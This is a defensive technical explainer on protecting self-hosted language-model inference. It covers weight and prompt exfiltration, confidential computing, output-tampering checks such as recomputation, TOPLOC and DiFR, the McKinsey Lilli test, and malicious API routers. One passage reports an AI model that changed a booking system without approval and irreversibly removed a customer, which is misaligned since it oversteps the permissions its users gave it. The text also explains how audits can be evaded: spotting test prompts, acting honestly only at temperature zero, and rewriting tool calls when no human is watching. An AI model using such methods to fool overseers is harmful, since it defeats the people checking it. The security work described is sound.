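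Even for weights, 11.6 days is optimistic. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model can store each parameter in half a byte, which cuts the time to 5.8 days. If the limit applies to each server separately, a thief who controls ten can send a tenth of the file from each and finish the full 1 TB in a little over a day. The company should therefore limit the combined traffic at the point where it leaves the group of servers. The limit shouldn't apply to the connection from model storage to the servers, because a server would then need 11.6 days to load its own model.

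The limit also only buys time. If nobody notices the unusual traffic within those 11.6 days, the thief gets everything anyway.

A volume cap limits the total amount of data sent over a period, such as a day, and works best when set separately for each destination. At 200 KB per second, the shop's server sends about 17 GB of answers to the gateway each day. A single cap for all traffic would have to be higher than that, and a million stolen prompts would take up no more than half of it. But the server sends only short requests to model storage, so a cap of 100 MB a day on that connection wouldn't interfere with normal work, and a thief would soon exceed it.

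### Ways out that the rules allow

A list of allowed destinations stops a thief from sending data straight to their own machine, but the thief may be able to send it to a destination on the list. For example, if a company allows a public model registry so that its servers can download models, a thief could open an account there and upload stolen data disguised as a model. The company can avoid this by keeping its own copies of the models it needs and removing the registry from the list, or by using a proxy that allows downloads but not uploads.

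An attacker can also get data out through the server's answers. *Here is a GIFT* demonstrates this on an old version of vLLM with a known flaw that lets an attacker run code (CVE-2025-24357). The attack replaced the function that looks up which parts of the KV cache belong to which request with one that always returned the first request's cache. Two test users, Alice and Bob, then greeted the model at the same time, and both received an answer that began "Hello, Alice!"

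A thief with an ordinary customer account could collect other people's data in this way. The data would leave through the gateway as a normal reply, so no destination rule would block it. A quota for each customer would limit the loss. With a quota of 100,000 tokens a day, roughly 400 KB of text, the thief could receive at most about 50 prompts of 8 KB a day.

### Keeping less data, in a less readable form

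Prompts are easy to move, so the best protection is to keep fewer of them on the server. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 10,000 prompts a day. If the company keeps logs for a year, an intruder who can read them gets 3.65 million prompts. If it deletes the logs after a week, the intruder gets 70,000, or 98% fewer.

But deleting logs early makes some attacks harder to detect. Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's document. One reason is that criminals have used stolen API keys to attack the customers they belonged to, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

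The shop has less need for the full text, because its assistant does one narrow job. It could delete the text after a week but keep each request's time, key, token count and destination for several months. The shop could then still see that one key had suddenly sent fifty times its usual traffic, though not what a suspicious prompt contained.

Redaction removes sensitive details before the company stores or sends text. Software can find card numbers and API keys fairly reliably because they follow fixed patterns, but it is much worse at finding a customer's mention of an illness. Redaction is still worth doing, because the attacker got further by using credentials left in the records from Cursor's coding agents.

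If the shop redacts only its logs, an intruder on the inference server can still see the full prompts. It would be better for the shop's application to replace the customer's name, address and order number with placeholders before it sends the prompt, then put the real values back into the answer. This keeps those details out of the live prompt, the KV cache and the logs. The model rarely needs a street address to decide whether a kettle qualifies for a refund, but placeholders work less well for tasks that depend on the details, such as estimating a delivery time.

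Encryption protects data only from someone who doesn't have the key. Disk encryption helps if someone steals the disk or copies it from outside, but not against an intruder on the running server, because the operating system decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. The company can have the server encrypt logs with a public key and keep the private key needed to decrypt them on another machine. An intruder who copies the stored logs then can't read them, though they can still read whatever the server handles while they are there.

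Encrypting the KV cache slows inference more. In one test in *Here is a GIFT*, throughput fell by 11% when the system encrypted cache data moving between the GPU and ordinary memory, but by only 1.9% when the data went to a protected memory area instead. An 11% loss may be acceptable for a company that keeps the cache on a shared disk. Otherwise, it is better to keep the cache on the machine and delete it when the conversation ends.

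### How AI developers protect weights

Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these "egress bandwidth controls" as part of the stricter security that the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. Security systems can block the traffic if it looks unusual.

The company called these controls preliminary and experimental, and gave no figure for the limit. It expected the limit to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy out the weights before someone noticed. Eventually, it might have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. A model that serves customers over the internet can't be fully cut off, so this would require a narrow, closely controlled channel for prompts and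 answers.

To set a limit, Anthropic had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect attacks. A smaller company would probably benefit in the same way, and this might help it more than the limit itself.

Anthropic's announcement *Activating ASL3 protections* describes bandwidth controls as more specific to protecting weights than most of the company's 100-plus other measures. Many of the others were already common practice elsewhere. For example, an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access ends automatically. Outside companies that host the models must meet equivalent requirements.

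Anthropic says it designed these protections against criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and some insiders, but not against states that target the company specifically. They also don't cover insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights, and those employees could steal the weights most easily.

The August 2026 update still lists bandwidth limits among ten controls on weights. According to ai.rud.is, the public version hides caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have matured since 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that neither it nor any other leading developer can stop the most capable state attackers. It expects the problem to get harder as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and as other ways of copying a model's abilities become more difficult.

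In 2024 RAND, a US research organization, defined the five security levels usually used to judge how well model weights are protected. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, and making the weights harder to extract through the interfaces that programs use to reach the model.

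Anthropic has since changed what it promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a copy of the company's 2026 announcement, cites RAND's conclusion that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will require help from national security agencies. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on. It makes little sense to promise a level of security that no company can reach alone, but people who trusted the earlier promise still lost something.

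A company that runs models for its own use can benefit from these measures even if it can't stop a foreign intelligence service. The second approval and the bandwidth limit cost little compared with GPUs, and both also help against ordinary criminals.

### Confidential computing step by step

Encryption normally stops protecting data once a program starts using the data, because the program needs it in readable form. To protect data during use, confidential computing relies on the processor, the GPU, a virtual machine and a key service that the owner of the weights controls.

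1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts them in storage. The cloud provider can copy the file but not read it.
2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the host's operating system and administrators see only scrambled data. AMD and Intel both sell processors that can do this.
3. As the virtual machine starts, the processor records a fingerprint of the software, which changes if anyone alters even one byte.
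4. The key service sends a random number. The processor signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer, and the GPU provides similar evidence about itself. This is attestation. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.
5. The key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key for the weights through an encrypted channel that ends inside the virtual machine.
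6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The application that sends prompts can check the same evidence first, and then encrypt each prompt so that only the virtual machine can read it.

Whenever the company patches a flaw in its engine, it needs to remove the old version from the list of approved software. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the host can start the old version, receive the key and exploit the flaw. The fingerprint covers only what the virtual machine measured. If the engine later downloads a chat template or a Python file, attestation won't reveal a change to that file unless the approved software checks it.

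Confidential computing may often reduce speed by less than the 15.0% and 17.5% that Wang and colleagues measured. *Here is a GIFT* tested a confidential system that also separates users from each other, using the same type of GPU, an H100. The system lost up to 3.2% of its speed with vLLM and 6.7% with another engine, DistServe. Compared with the unmodified engines already running in confidential mode, the losses were 1.7% and 2.4%.

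The loss rose to 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. Most of this loss came from the encrypted link between processor and GPU. The tests moved little KV cache across this link, so a busy server that often moves its cache to ordinary memory could lose more. Wang and colleagues' higher figures are the safer basis for planning until an operator has measured their own traffic.

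#### Physical attacks

Confidential computing is weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between the processor and its memory modules, built from parts costing less than $1,000. Memory encryption on recent Intel and AMD server processors always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same output, so the researchers could recognize repeated values and use them to recover secret keys, including keys that sign attestation evidence.

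An attacker with such a key can make an ordinary machine look like a protected one, and the key service will then send it the key that decrypts the weights. This also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. Battering RAM, another attack from that autumn, used a $50 device on DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to prevent.

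These attacks require physical access to the hardware and control of its software, so a remote criminal can't carry them out alone. But a dishonest data center employee might be able to, and protection from the provider is the main reason to buy confidential computing. A company with very valuable weights should ask who can physically reach the machines, and have its key service accept only specific processors in known locations rather than any genuine processor.

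#### Why an engine flaw gets around it

Attestation proves that the approved software started, but not that the software is free of flaws. If an attacker takes over the engine with a malicious request, the attacker's code runs inside the protected virtual machine, where the processor decrypts memory for it just as it does for the engine. The Ollama flaw would have worked there too, because Ollama was reading its own memory.

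Such flaws are likely to keep appearing. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* reports ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, a library that many desktop and server programs use to run models. Programmers have to manage its memory by hand, and in several places one part of the program can free memory that another is still using.

Confidential computing is therefore worth paying for if the company doesn't trust the provider, the host's administrators or other customers on the same hardware. But it may make an outsider's attack through the API harder to investigate, because the host's monitoring tools can't inspect the inside of the virtual machine.

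### Protecting users from a compromised engine

By contrast, GIFT, the August 2026 research prototype that tracks each user's data through the GPU, trusts the operating system and virtualization software but assumes an attacker already controls the inference engine. A variant, GIFT-CC, adds confidential computing and doesn't trust the host either.

GIFT lets the inference engine handle only encrypted prompts and puts a small program, the monitor, in control of the GPU. This works because the engine's CPU code mostly decides where data should go and when. It doesn't need to read the data, because the GPU does the computing. The monitor runs in its own virtual machine and has 5,600 lines of code, compared with 146,000 for vLLM.

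The user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key. The engine schedules the encrypted prompt as usual, then calls the monitor to run each GPU operation. The monitor decrypts the tokens, moves them to the GPU and records which user owns each region of GPU memory. Before running an operation, it checks whether the result would mix data from different users and blocks the operation if so. Finally, it encrypts each answer with its owner's key. In the Alice and Bob attack, the monitor would not have combined Alice's cache with Bob's request.

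Earlier attempts to track data on GPUs made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower because they checked every instruction. GIFT instead relies on an advance analysis of how data moves through each type of GPU operation, and its monitor tracks whole blocks of memory rather than single numbers. *Here is a GIFT* gives the example of a simple operation on a table with *B* rows and *H* columns, with one user per row. Tracking every number takes 7 × *B* × *H* steps, while GIFT takes 2 × *B* + 1. For 32 rows and 5,000 columns, that is 65 steps instead of 1.12 million. The monitor also does this work on the CPU while the GPU runs earlier operations.

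Besides the small loss of throughput, GIFT used up to 1.24 extra processor cores and less than 130 MB of memory. A server running GIFT could accept up to 5% fewer requests at the same response times. The GIFT-CC tests used a single H100, so they don't show how it performs when a model is spread across several GPUs.

A company would have to give up some features to use this design. The gateway could no longer read prompts, so it couldn't filter them for harmful content or remove personal details. Customers probably couldn't share cached text either, because each region of memory that holds private data can have only one owner. If their prompts all begin with the same long instructions, losing that sharing would slow the system more than the published figures suggest.

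Developers also have to write the rules for each new type of GPU operation partly by hand. The current library covers 29 types, enough for common models. If the code for an operation is secret, developers have to infer the rule from the operation's behavior, and the guarantee may no longer hold. GIFT doesn't address leaks through timing, so an intruder could still learn when each customer sends a request and roughly how long the request is.

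GIFT also doesn't check that answers are correct. *Here is a GIFT* assumes that users can detect clearly degraded or wrong output, which is reasonable for a garbled paragraph but much less so for the shop's refunds. An intruder who controls the engine might still be able to make the model produce a wrong refund amount from the customer's own data, and the monitor would encrypt and deliver it like any other answer.

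## Checking that outputs have not been altered

To detect whether an intruder has altered a refund in the model's reply, the company needs something to check the reply against, such as an approved copy of the model's instructions or an answer to the same request computed on another machine. Which check works depends on where the intruder interfered.

### Where an answer can change

Besides the weights, an answer depends on the system prompt (the application's standing instructions to the model) and the decoding settings, which control how the engine picks each token from the model's scores. One of these settings, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the engine always picks the highest-scoring token.

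In the table, recomputation means running a recorded request again on a separate, clean server.

| What changes | Access the attacker needs | Trace it leaves | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or an adapter | Write access to model storage, or to an engine function that updates weights | A changed file, or none if the change is only in memory | Signed files for changes in storage, recomputation for both |
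| System prompt or chat template | Write access to the database, configuration or model folder that holds it | A changed record or file | Comparison with an approved copy |
| Decoding settings | Control of the gateway or the engine's configuration | A changed setting, if anyone records the settings | Recomputation with the approved settings and the same random seed |
| Engine code | Remote code execution, or write access to the container image | A changed file, or none if the change is only in memory | Attestation for changes made before startup, recomputation for later ones |
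| Cached state | Write access to a shared cache, or an engine flaw that an ordinary user can trigger | Usually none | Recomputation with an empty cache |
| Finished response | Control of the gateway or another proxy | A mismatch between the server's record and the application's | Signed responses |

Recomputing an output from the recorded prompt does not reveal whether the prompt itself was altered. If someone changes the shop's system prompt to approve every refund, the inference server will correctly follow that instruction, and a clean server given the same prompt will approve the same refund. To catch the change, the checker has to rebuild the prompt from the approved instructions and the customer's message.

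Answers can also go wrong by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped its servers from picking the most likely tokens. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back, and the bug went undetected for weeks. Checking outputs for tampering should also reveal some faults like this.

### The test of McKinsey's Lilli

In February 2026 the security company CodeWall tested Lilli, an AI platform used by more than 43,000 employees of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, its AI agent started with only a domain name and gained read and write access to the production database within two hours.

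The agent found more than 200 documented API paths, 22 of which required no login. One of those paths stored users' search queries and copied field names from the request straight into a database command. An outsider could therefore change the command, a flaw known as SQL injection. CodeWall reported the problem on March 1, and McKinsey closed all the unauthenticated paths the next day.

CodeWall says the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts, among other data. The same database held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall counts 95 configurations, including both prompts and model settings, though ig.technology describes all 95 as system prompts. An attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single database command, without deploying any code. CodeWall doesn't report that anyone did, and says its own testing was limited to confirming the flaws.

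McKinsey replied that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that anyone had compromised client data. CodeWall had listed 728,000 files among its findings, but McKinsey said the underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a personal commentary based on public information, finds the flaw credible but the claimed scope not fully supported by evidence. That seems fair, especially since CodeWall sells this kind of testing.

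The reply about client data doesn't establish whether the prompts were altered. CodeWall claims that modifying a prompt leaves no log trail, which is true only if the database isn't set to record changes. An operator can turn on change logging, give the application read-only access to its prompts, and have another machine regularly compare them with an approved copy. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, called the causes classic application security failures. The usual defenses against SQL injection would also have protected the prompts.

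### Wrong answers caused by another user's request

Some attackers may not need any write access. Zhao and colleagues used GRIEF, an automated tester, to send overlapping requests to vLLM and SGLang. They assumed the attacker was an ordinary API user who could control only their own requests and when to send them.

GRIEF runs a timed script that sets when each request starts, which requests share text, and when a client cancels or disconnects. It changes the timing, adds or removes events, or joins parts of two scripts, then checks for delays, errors and odd cache activity. When an answer changes, GRIEF replays the script and finds the first token that differs. If the model scored the two tokens almost equally, GRIEF treats the difference as harmless. A large gap between the scores suggests a real fault.

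The paper reports 15 potential flaws, but its breakdown by type adds up to only 13. Seven corrupted data or broke the separation between users, four slowed other users down, and two crashed or stalled the server. The engines' developers confirmed all seven flaws in the first group, two of the slowdowns and one crash.

Zhao and colleagues measured how one of the cache faults, CVE-2026-7141, affects answers. They switched from their small test model, with half a billion parameters, to one with 8 billion and gave it school arithmetic problems. They ran each problem alone, then next to a harmless request, then next to a request that triggered the fault. For one problem, the model correctly answered 87 when the problem ran alone. Next to the trigger, it answered 63 in all ten trials because it left out one of the numbers it had to add, though its reasoning still read fluently.

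In another problem, the model reached the right answer, 20, but kept rechecking its work until the reply was cut short. The scoring software took the last number it found, which was 40. Software that extracts a refund amount from free text could make the same mistake.

A later experiment suggests that the attacker's own text doesn't end up in the victim's answer, although the paper describes one wrong value as copied from another request. Zhao and colleagues tried three unrelated trigger prompts, and each victim's wrong answer was bit-for-bit the same with all three. An attacker could therefore make somebody's refund amount wrong but probably couldn't choose the new amount. The attacker also couldn't choose a particular victim.

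Checking the signatures on model files can't reveal this kind of fault, because no file has changed. Rerunning the victim's request alone on a clean server can reveal it, if the checker can tell a real fault from ordinary variation in outputs.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Uncompromised servers often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added.

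Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU keeps more digits, but it adds many thousands of products for each token, so the order of addition can still change the result.

The order in which the GPU adds numbers often depends on how busy the server is. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarizes a 2025 finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that the main cause of this variation is batch size, the number of requests processed together. When customers send more requests, the engine processes more of them together, and the GPU software divides up its additions differently. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that the number of other requests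 in the batch could change an answer's scores, but the text of those requests never did.

The differences are tiny, so they usually matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. *MarginGate* (2026) measured how often a different batch size changed the next token when the two answers had been identical up to that point. For two Llama models, the rate was between 0.32% and 0.59% per token. At 0.5%, the chance that a 200-token answer changes somewhere is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Once one token differs, the tokens after it can differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers.

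A checker that raised an alarm at every difference would therefore be useless. One remedy is to make the engine give the same output whenever it gets the same input. Both vLLM and SGLang offer modes meant to do this, and *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested them by comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations of the two engines' modes had mismatches in every category of test. One vLLM configuration matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed.

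Another of their tests matters more for checking answers. An engine generates an answer one token at a time, but a checker can process the finished answer faster by taking it all at once. On Gemma, that vLLM configuration gave identical scores for the two methods in only 5 of 384 comparisons. A mismatch doesn't always change the token, but a checker that required identical scores would reject almost everything.

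Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. *BlockLock* (2026) presents a method that keeps the shape of each batch fixed, and reports exact reproduction in tests on three types of GPU with batches of up to 16 requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that replays tokens in a fixed order before releasing them to the user. This makes answers repeatable, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the server, because the replay runs on that same server. Qin and colleagues also point out that a repeatable system can still give wrong answers; a tampered model can produce the same false refund every time.

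Alternatively, the operator can leave the inference engine as it is and record the conditions it runs under. Cankaya got bit-identical results from unmodified software by fixing the GPU type, exact weights, software versions, batch size and the way the model was split across GPUs. This did not work for some compressed models whose GPU code adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to record one extra number per processing step, or somewhat more if the engine processes prompts and generates answers in the same step.

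### Signatures, attestation and test prompts

The company can do some checks without recomputing anything. A digital signature is a short value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The check fails if even one byte of the signed data changes.

The company should sign the weights, adapters, chat template and default decoding settings as one set. If it signs only the weights, an attacker can replace the template without invalidating the signature. An intruder who controls the server can skip the check that runs when the model loads, so another machine should also check the files in storage against the signature. Neither check can detect changes to weights in a running server's memory.

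Attestation covers the software only as it started, not what happened to it an hour later.

The company can check the running system with fixed test prompts. It might send 50 of them at temperature zero every hour and compare the answers with approved ones, allowing for small differences. This takes little compute and would quickly reveal a replaced model or a badly altered system prompt. But an intruder may learn to recognize the test prompts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) plans for a dishonest provider that spots known audit prompts and sends them to the genuine model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could also behave honestly only at temperature zero. New, realistic prompts sent from an ordinary customer account are harder to recognize, but they still can't catch an intruder who changes answers for just one real customer.

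Signing protects an answer after it leaves the inference server. The server signs the answer, and the shop's application checks the signature before it acts. If someone at the gateway changes 40 to 400, the signature no longer matches. The signature should cover the answer, the request and a random number that the application chooses. Otherwise, an attacker could save a genuine signed refund and send it again in reply to a different request.

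Some gateways have good reasons to change a response, such as converting its format or removing personal details, and others rewrite tool calls. These gateways should pass on the original signed response along with their own version. If the application receives a response piece by piece, it shouldn't carry out a tool call until the signature for the whole call has arrived.

If the inference server holds the private key, an intruder on that server can use it to sign a false refund. Moving the key to a separate signing device stops the intruder from copying it, but the device will still sign whatever the server sends. A valid signature shows which server sent the answer and that nobody has changed it since. The company has to compute the answer again to find out whether it is what the model would have produced.

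### Recomputing answers on a clean server

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking whether outputs have been altered. The API server, which sits between users and the inference server, logs each request, answer and random seed, along with the model and software versions. A separate verification server later reruns a random sample of the logged requests. If an answer differs too much from what the model should have produced, the security team investigates.

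Rinberg and colleagues designed the system to catch thieves who hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. For a 1 TB model, they estimate it would increase the time needed for such a theft from about a day to more than 200 days. The same comparison can reveal altered answers, because both kinds of attacker make the server send text that the model wouldn't have chosen.

The clean server must get its model from a trusted source. If both servers load weights from storage that the intruder changed, they will produce the same wrong answer, and comparing their outputs won't reveal the change. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest using simpler software on the verification server. The software doesn't need to be fast, because the server already has the finished answer and can process all the tokens together, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating them one by one.

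#### Comparing internal values

TOPLOC records a fingerprint of a model's internal calculations as the model generates text. Every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. Large values vary less from one GPU to another, so the checker can allow for small rounding differences and still detect a different model.

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) report in *TOPLOC* that their tests produced no false positives and no false negatives. The method detected replaced models and added system prompts, including a short one that told the model to praise tacos. The checker rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ substantially, and the taco prompt changed at least 67. But Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at error statistics from these same experiments, so the results may not hold on new data. They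 also expect small changes to prompts or weights to be much harder to detect.

A more serious gap for the shop is that TOPLOC can confirm that the model processed a piece of text, but not that the model generated it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a malicious provider could write any text, feed it through the genuine model and record a valid fingerprint. An intruder could do this with the 400-euro refund.

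#### Comparing the chosen tokens

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the server's choice of each token. When the temperature is above zero, many engines add a random amount, generated from a seed, to each candidate token's score and pick the token with the highest total. A checker with the same weights, settings and seed can therefore work out which token the server should have picked.

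Suppose the model gives "40" a score of 9.0 and "400" a score of 3.0, and the seed adds 0.5 to the first and 1.2 to the second. The totals are 9.5 and 4.2, so an uncompromised server picks "40". If the record contains "400", the checker measures a gap of 5.3. Rounding can change which of two tokens with nearly equal totals is picked, but a gap this large is a strong reason to investigate. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

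Accuracy is given as AUC, where 1 means that a test separates honest and faulty servers perfectly and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Token-DiFR needed about 300 output tokens to reach an AUC above 0.999 when detecting a model compressed to 4 bits per weight. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of the KV cache to 8 bits. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does, and needed only 2 tokens to detect the 4-bit model.

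| Method | What the checker compares | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recomputation (Cankaya) | Every bit | Identical results under fixed conditions | Needs the batch size for every step |
| TOPLOC | Large internal values | No errors in its own tests | Can't tell whether the model chose the text |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed internal values | Detects a 4-bit model from 2 tokens | Can't tell whether the model chose the text |
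| Token-DiFR | The chosen tokens | Detects a 4-bit model from 300 tokens | Needs the seed, and misses some small changes when GPU types vary |

The Token-DiFR figures are for a server that runs the wrong configuration for everyone. At the larger sizes, the method tests a whole batch of text rather than a single answer. An intruder who edits one refund changes perhaps one token in 200, and averaging would hide that change. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated bug affecting 1% of tokens and found that giving more weight to rare, large gaps helped. The shop should therefore check the largest gap in each answer as well as the average.

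All of these methods require the weights, so the shop can check its own model or an open one, but not a commercial provider's secret model. Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a provider prove an answer correct without revealing the weights, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and another 18 days to check the proof.

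### How many answers to check

The company can detect widespread tampering by recomputing a random sample of answers. If an intruder has altered a share *p* of all answers, the chance that *n* answers chosen independently at random are all genuine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them is altered is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the intruder has altered 0.1% of answers and the company checks 3,000 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered answer is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of answers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 3,000. For a company that handles 10,000 requests a day, 3,000 is 1% of a month's answers.

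The 95% chance holds only if recomputation detects every alteration. If it detects half of them, the 0.1% in the calculation becomes 0.05%, and the chance falls to about 78%. The sample would contain about three altered answers on average. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine ones, the security team would have to find those three among about 30 false alarms. Exact recomputation is attractive because a genuine answer should match completely, so any difference is worth investigating.

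The company may also want more than one example before it acts. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of messages are bad, checking 460 of them gives a 99% chance of finding at least one bad message, but finding at least 100 with the same confidence takes 12,460 checks.

The checked answers also have to be independent. Cankaya uses the same formula for 3,200 answers and gets a 96% chance of picking an altered one, but these answers come from 50 complete batches of 64. If an intruder alters whole batches, the company has made only 50 independent checks. With 0.1% of batches altered, the chance of picking an altered batch is about 5%. Choosing single answers from many different batches avoids this, though exact recomputation may still require knowing the size of each original batch.

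#### When the attacker targets one customer

Random checks work badly against an intruder who alters very few answers. Suppose the intruder changes three refunds for one customer in a month when the shop sends 300,000 answers. With 3,000 random checks, the chance of including any of the three altered answers is only 3%. To raise that to 95%, the company would have to recompute about 63% of its answers.

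The company can do much better by checking more of the answers that could cost it money. If 2% of answers trigger a refund, the company can recompute all 6,000 of them each month. It should still check a random sample of the others, because an intruder might instead make the assistant refuse refunds that customers are due. A company whose customers face similar risks could also check a few answers from each customer, so that small accounts are included.

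### Keeping records out of the intruder's reach

If the inference server writes the only record of its answers, an intruder can send the application a refund of 400 euros but log a refund of 40. The clean server will compute 40, match it to the log, and report no problem. The record must therefore show what the application received.

The gateway can keep this record if the company suspects only the inference server. If the gateway could also be compromised, the shop's application should keep its own copy. The system that stores the record should accept new entries but stop the servers from changing or deleting old ones. Rinberg and colleagues suggest signing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each entry with a key that only the logging device has. Other systems can keep copies of these hashes and later check that none has disappeared.

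The intruder also mustn't know in advance which answers the company will check, or they could leave those answers alone and alter the rest. The company should therefore choose the sample on another machine after the answers have gone out.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a related safeguard for an outside auditor. With each answer, the server sends a commitment, a short value that fixes what it recorded about its calculations without revealing them. The auditor looks like any other customer and asks for proof only after the answer has arrived, when the server can no longer change its record. However, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a committed record can still contain invalid calculations outside the part that an auditor checks.

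The random seed needs protection too. Suppose the genuine model has a 1% chance of granting 400 euros in a borderline case. An intruder who controls the seed can try 300 seeds and, by the same formula as before, has a 95% chance of finding one that produces the larger refund. Recomputing with that seed will give the same output, so the check will pass. The application or another trusted machine should therefore choose the seed and limit how often the server can retry. For refunds, the shop could instead use temperature zero.

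Keeping full requests and answers for recomputation conflicts with the advice to store fewer prompts. The company can reduce this conflict by drawing its sample daily, checking it promptly and deleting the text on the usual schedule. The verification server will process customers' complaints and hold a full copy of the weights, so it needs the same protection as the inference server. But it only needs to send out the result of each check, so the company can block nearly all its other outgoing traffic.

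## Limiting what altered outputs can do downstream

A company usually recomputes answers after an application has acted on them. By the time a check flags the shop's 400-euro refund, the money may be gone. The applications that receive the answers therefore need limits that work even before anyone detects the intruder.

### What a false answer does in each kind of use

| Use of the output | What a false answer does | How far it spreads | Can the company undo it? |
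|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that carry out tool calls | Runs a command, sends a message or moves money | Everything the agent has permission to change | Often for files with backups, rarely for payments and messages |
| Software built from generated code | Puts a flaw into a product | Every machine that installs the release | It can fix the code, but not recover data stolen through the flaw |
| Databases filled by extraction | Stores a wrong fact | Every report and program that reads the record | Yes, if it can find the affected records |
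| Automated decisions | Wrongly approves or refuses something | Usually one person or order at a time | Usually, though the person may already have suffered from the delay |
| Training on model-written data | Changes how a new model behaves | Every user of that model, and any model trained on its answers | Only by retraining from a clean copy |
| Safety classifiers | Lets something harmful through | Whatever the classifier was protecting | For future requests only |

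Agents need limits most urgently because they may act within seconds. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that, without approval, changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. Nobody had compromised a server, but an altered tool call would run with the assistant's permissions and could do the same damage.

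Generated code takes effect more slowly because it normally goes through review and tests before release, but a flaw that gets past them reaches every customer.

When a model extracts data from documents into database fields, other programs then copy those fields, so a wrong delivery address may end up in the warehouse system, the invoice and the sales report. If nobody recorded which model output each field came from, the company has to redo every extraction from the period of the compromise.

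A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a text or a requested action is harmful. A false "safe" verdict is hard to notice because it causes no damage by itself. If an intruder makes the classifier approve everything, harmless requests go through as before, and the company may not learn of the change until something harmful gets through.

### Routers that altered tool calls

The clearest field evidence of altered outputs comes from API routers, services that forward requests to several model providers. Many coding agents reach their models through routers that strangers run. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers. They bought access to 28 from sellers on Shopify and the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

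*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post that draws on the study's full text, describes the procedure. The researchers opened an account on each router and used it to run a coding agent on tasks that normally involve running commands and installing software. They ran every returned tool call in a sandbox and watched for unexpected connections and file changes. A separate analysis agent sorted the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call to use a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

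Nine routers did this, one paid and eight free. One of them behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another altered tool calls only in Rust or Go projects where the agent seemed to be working without human approval. Other routers may have had triggers that the tests never set off, so nine is a minimum.

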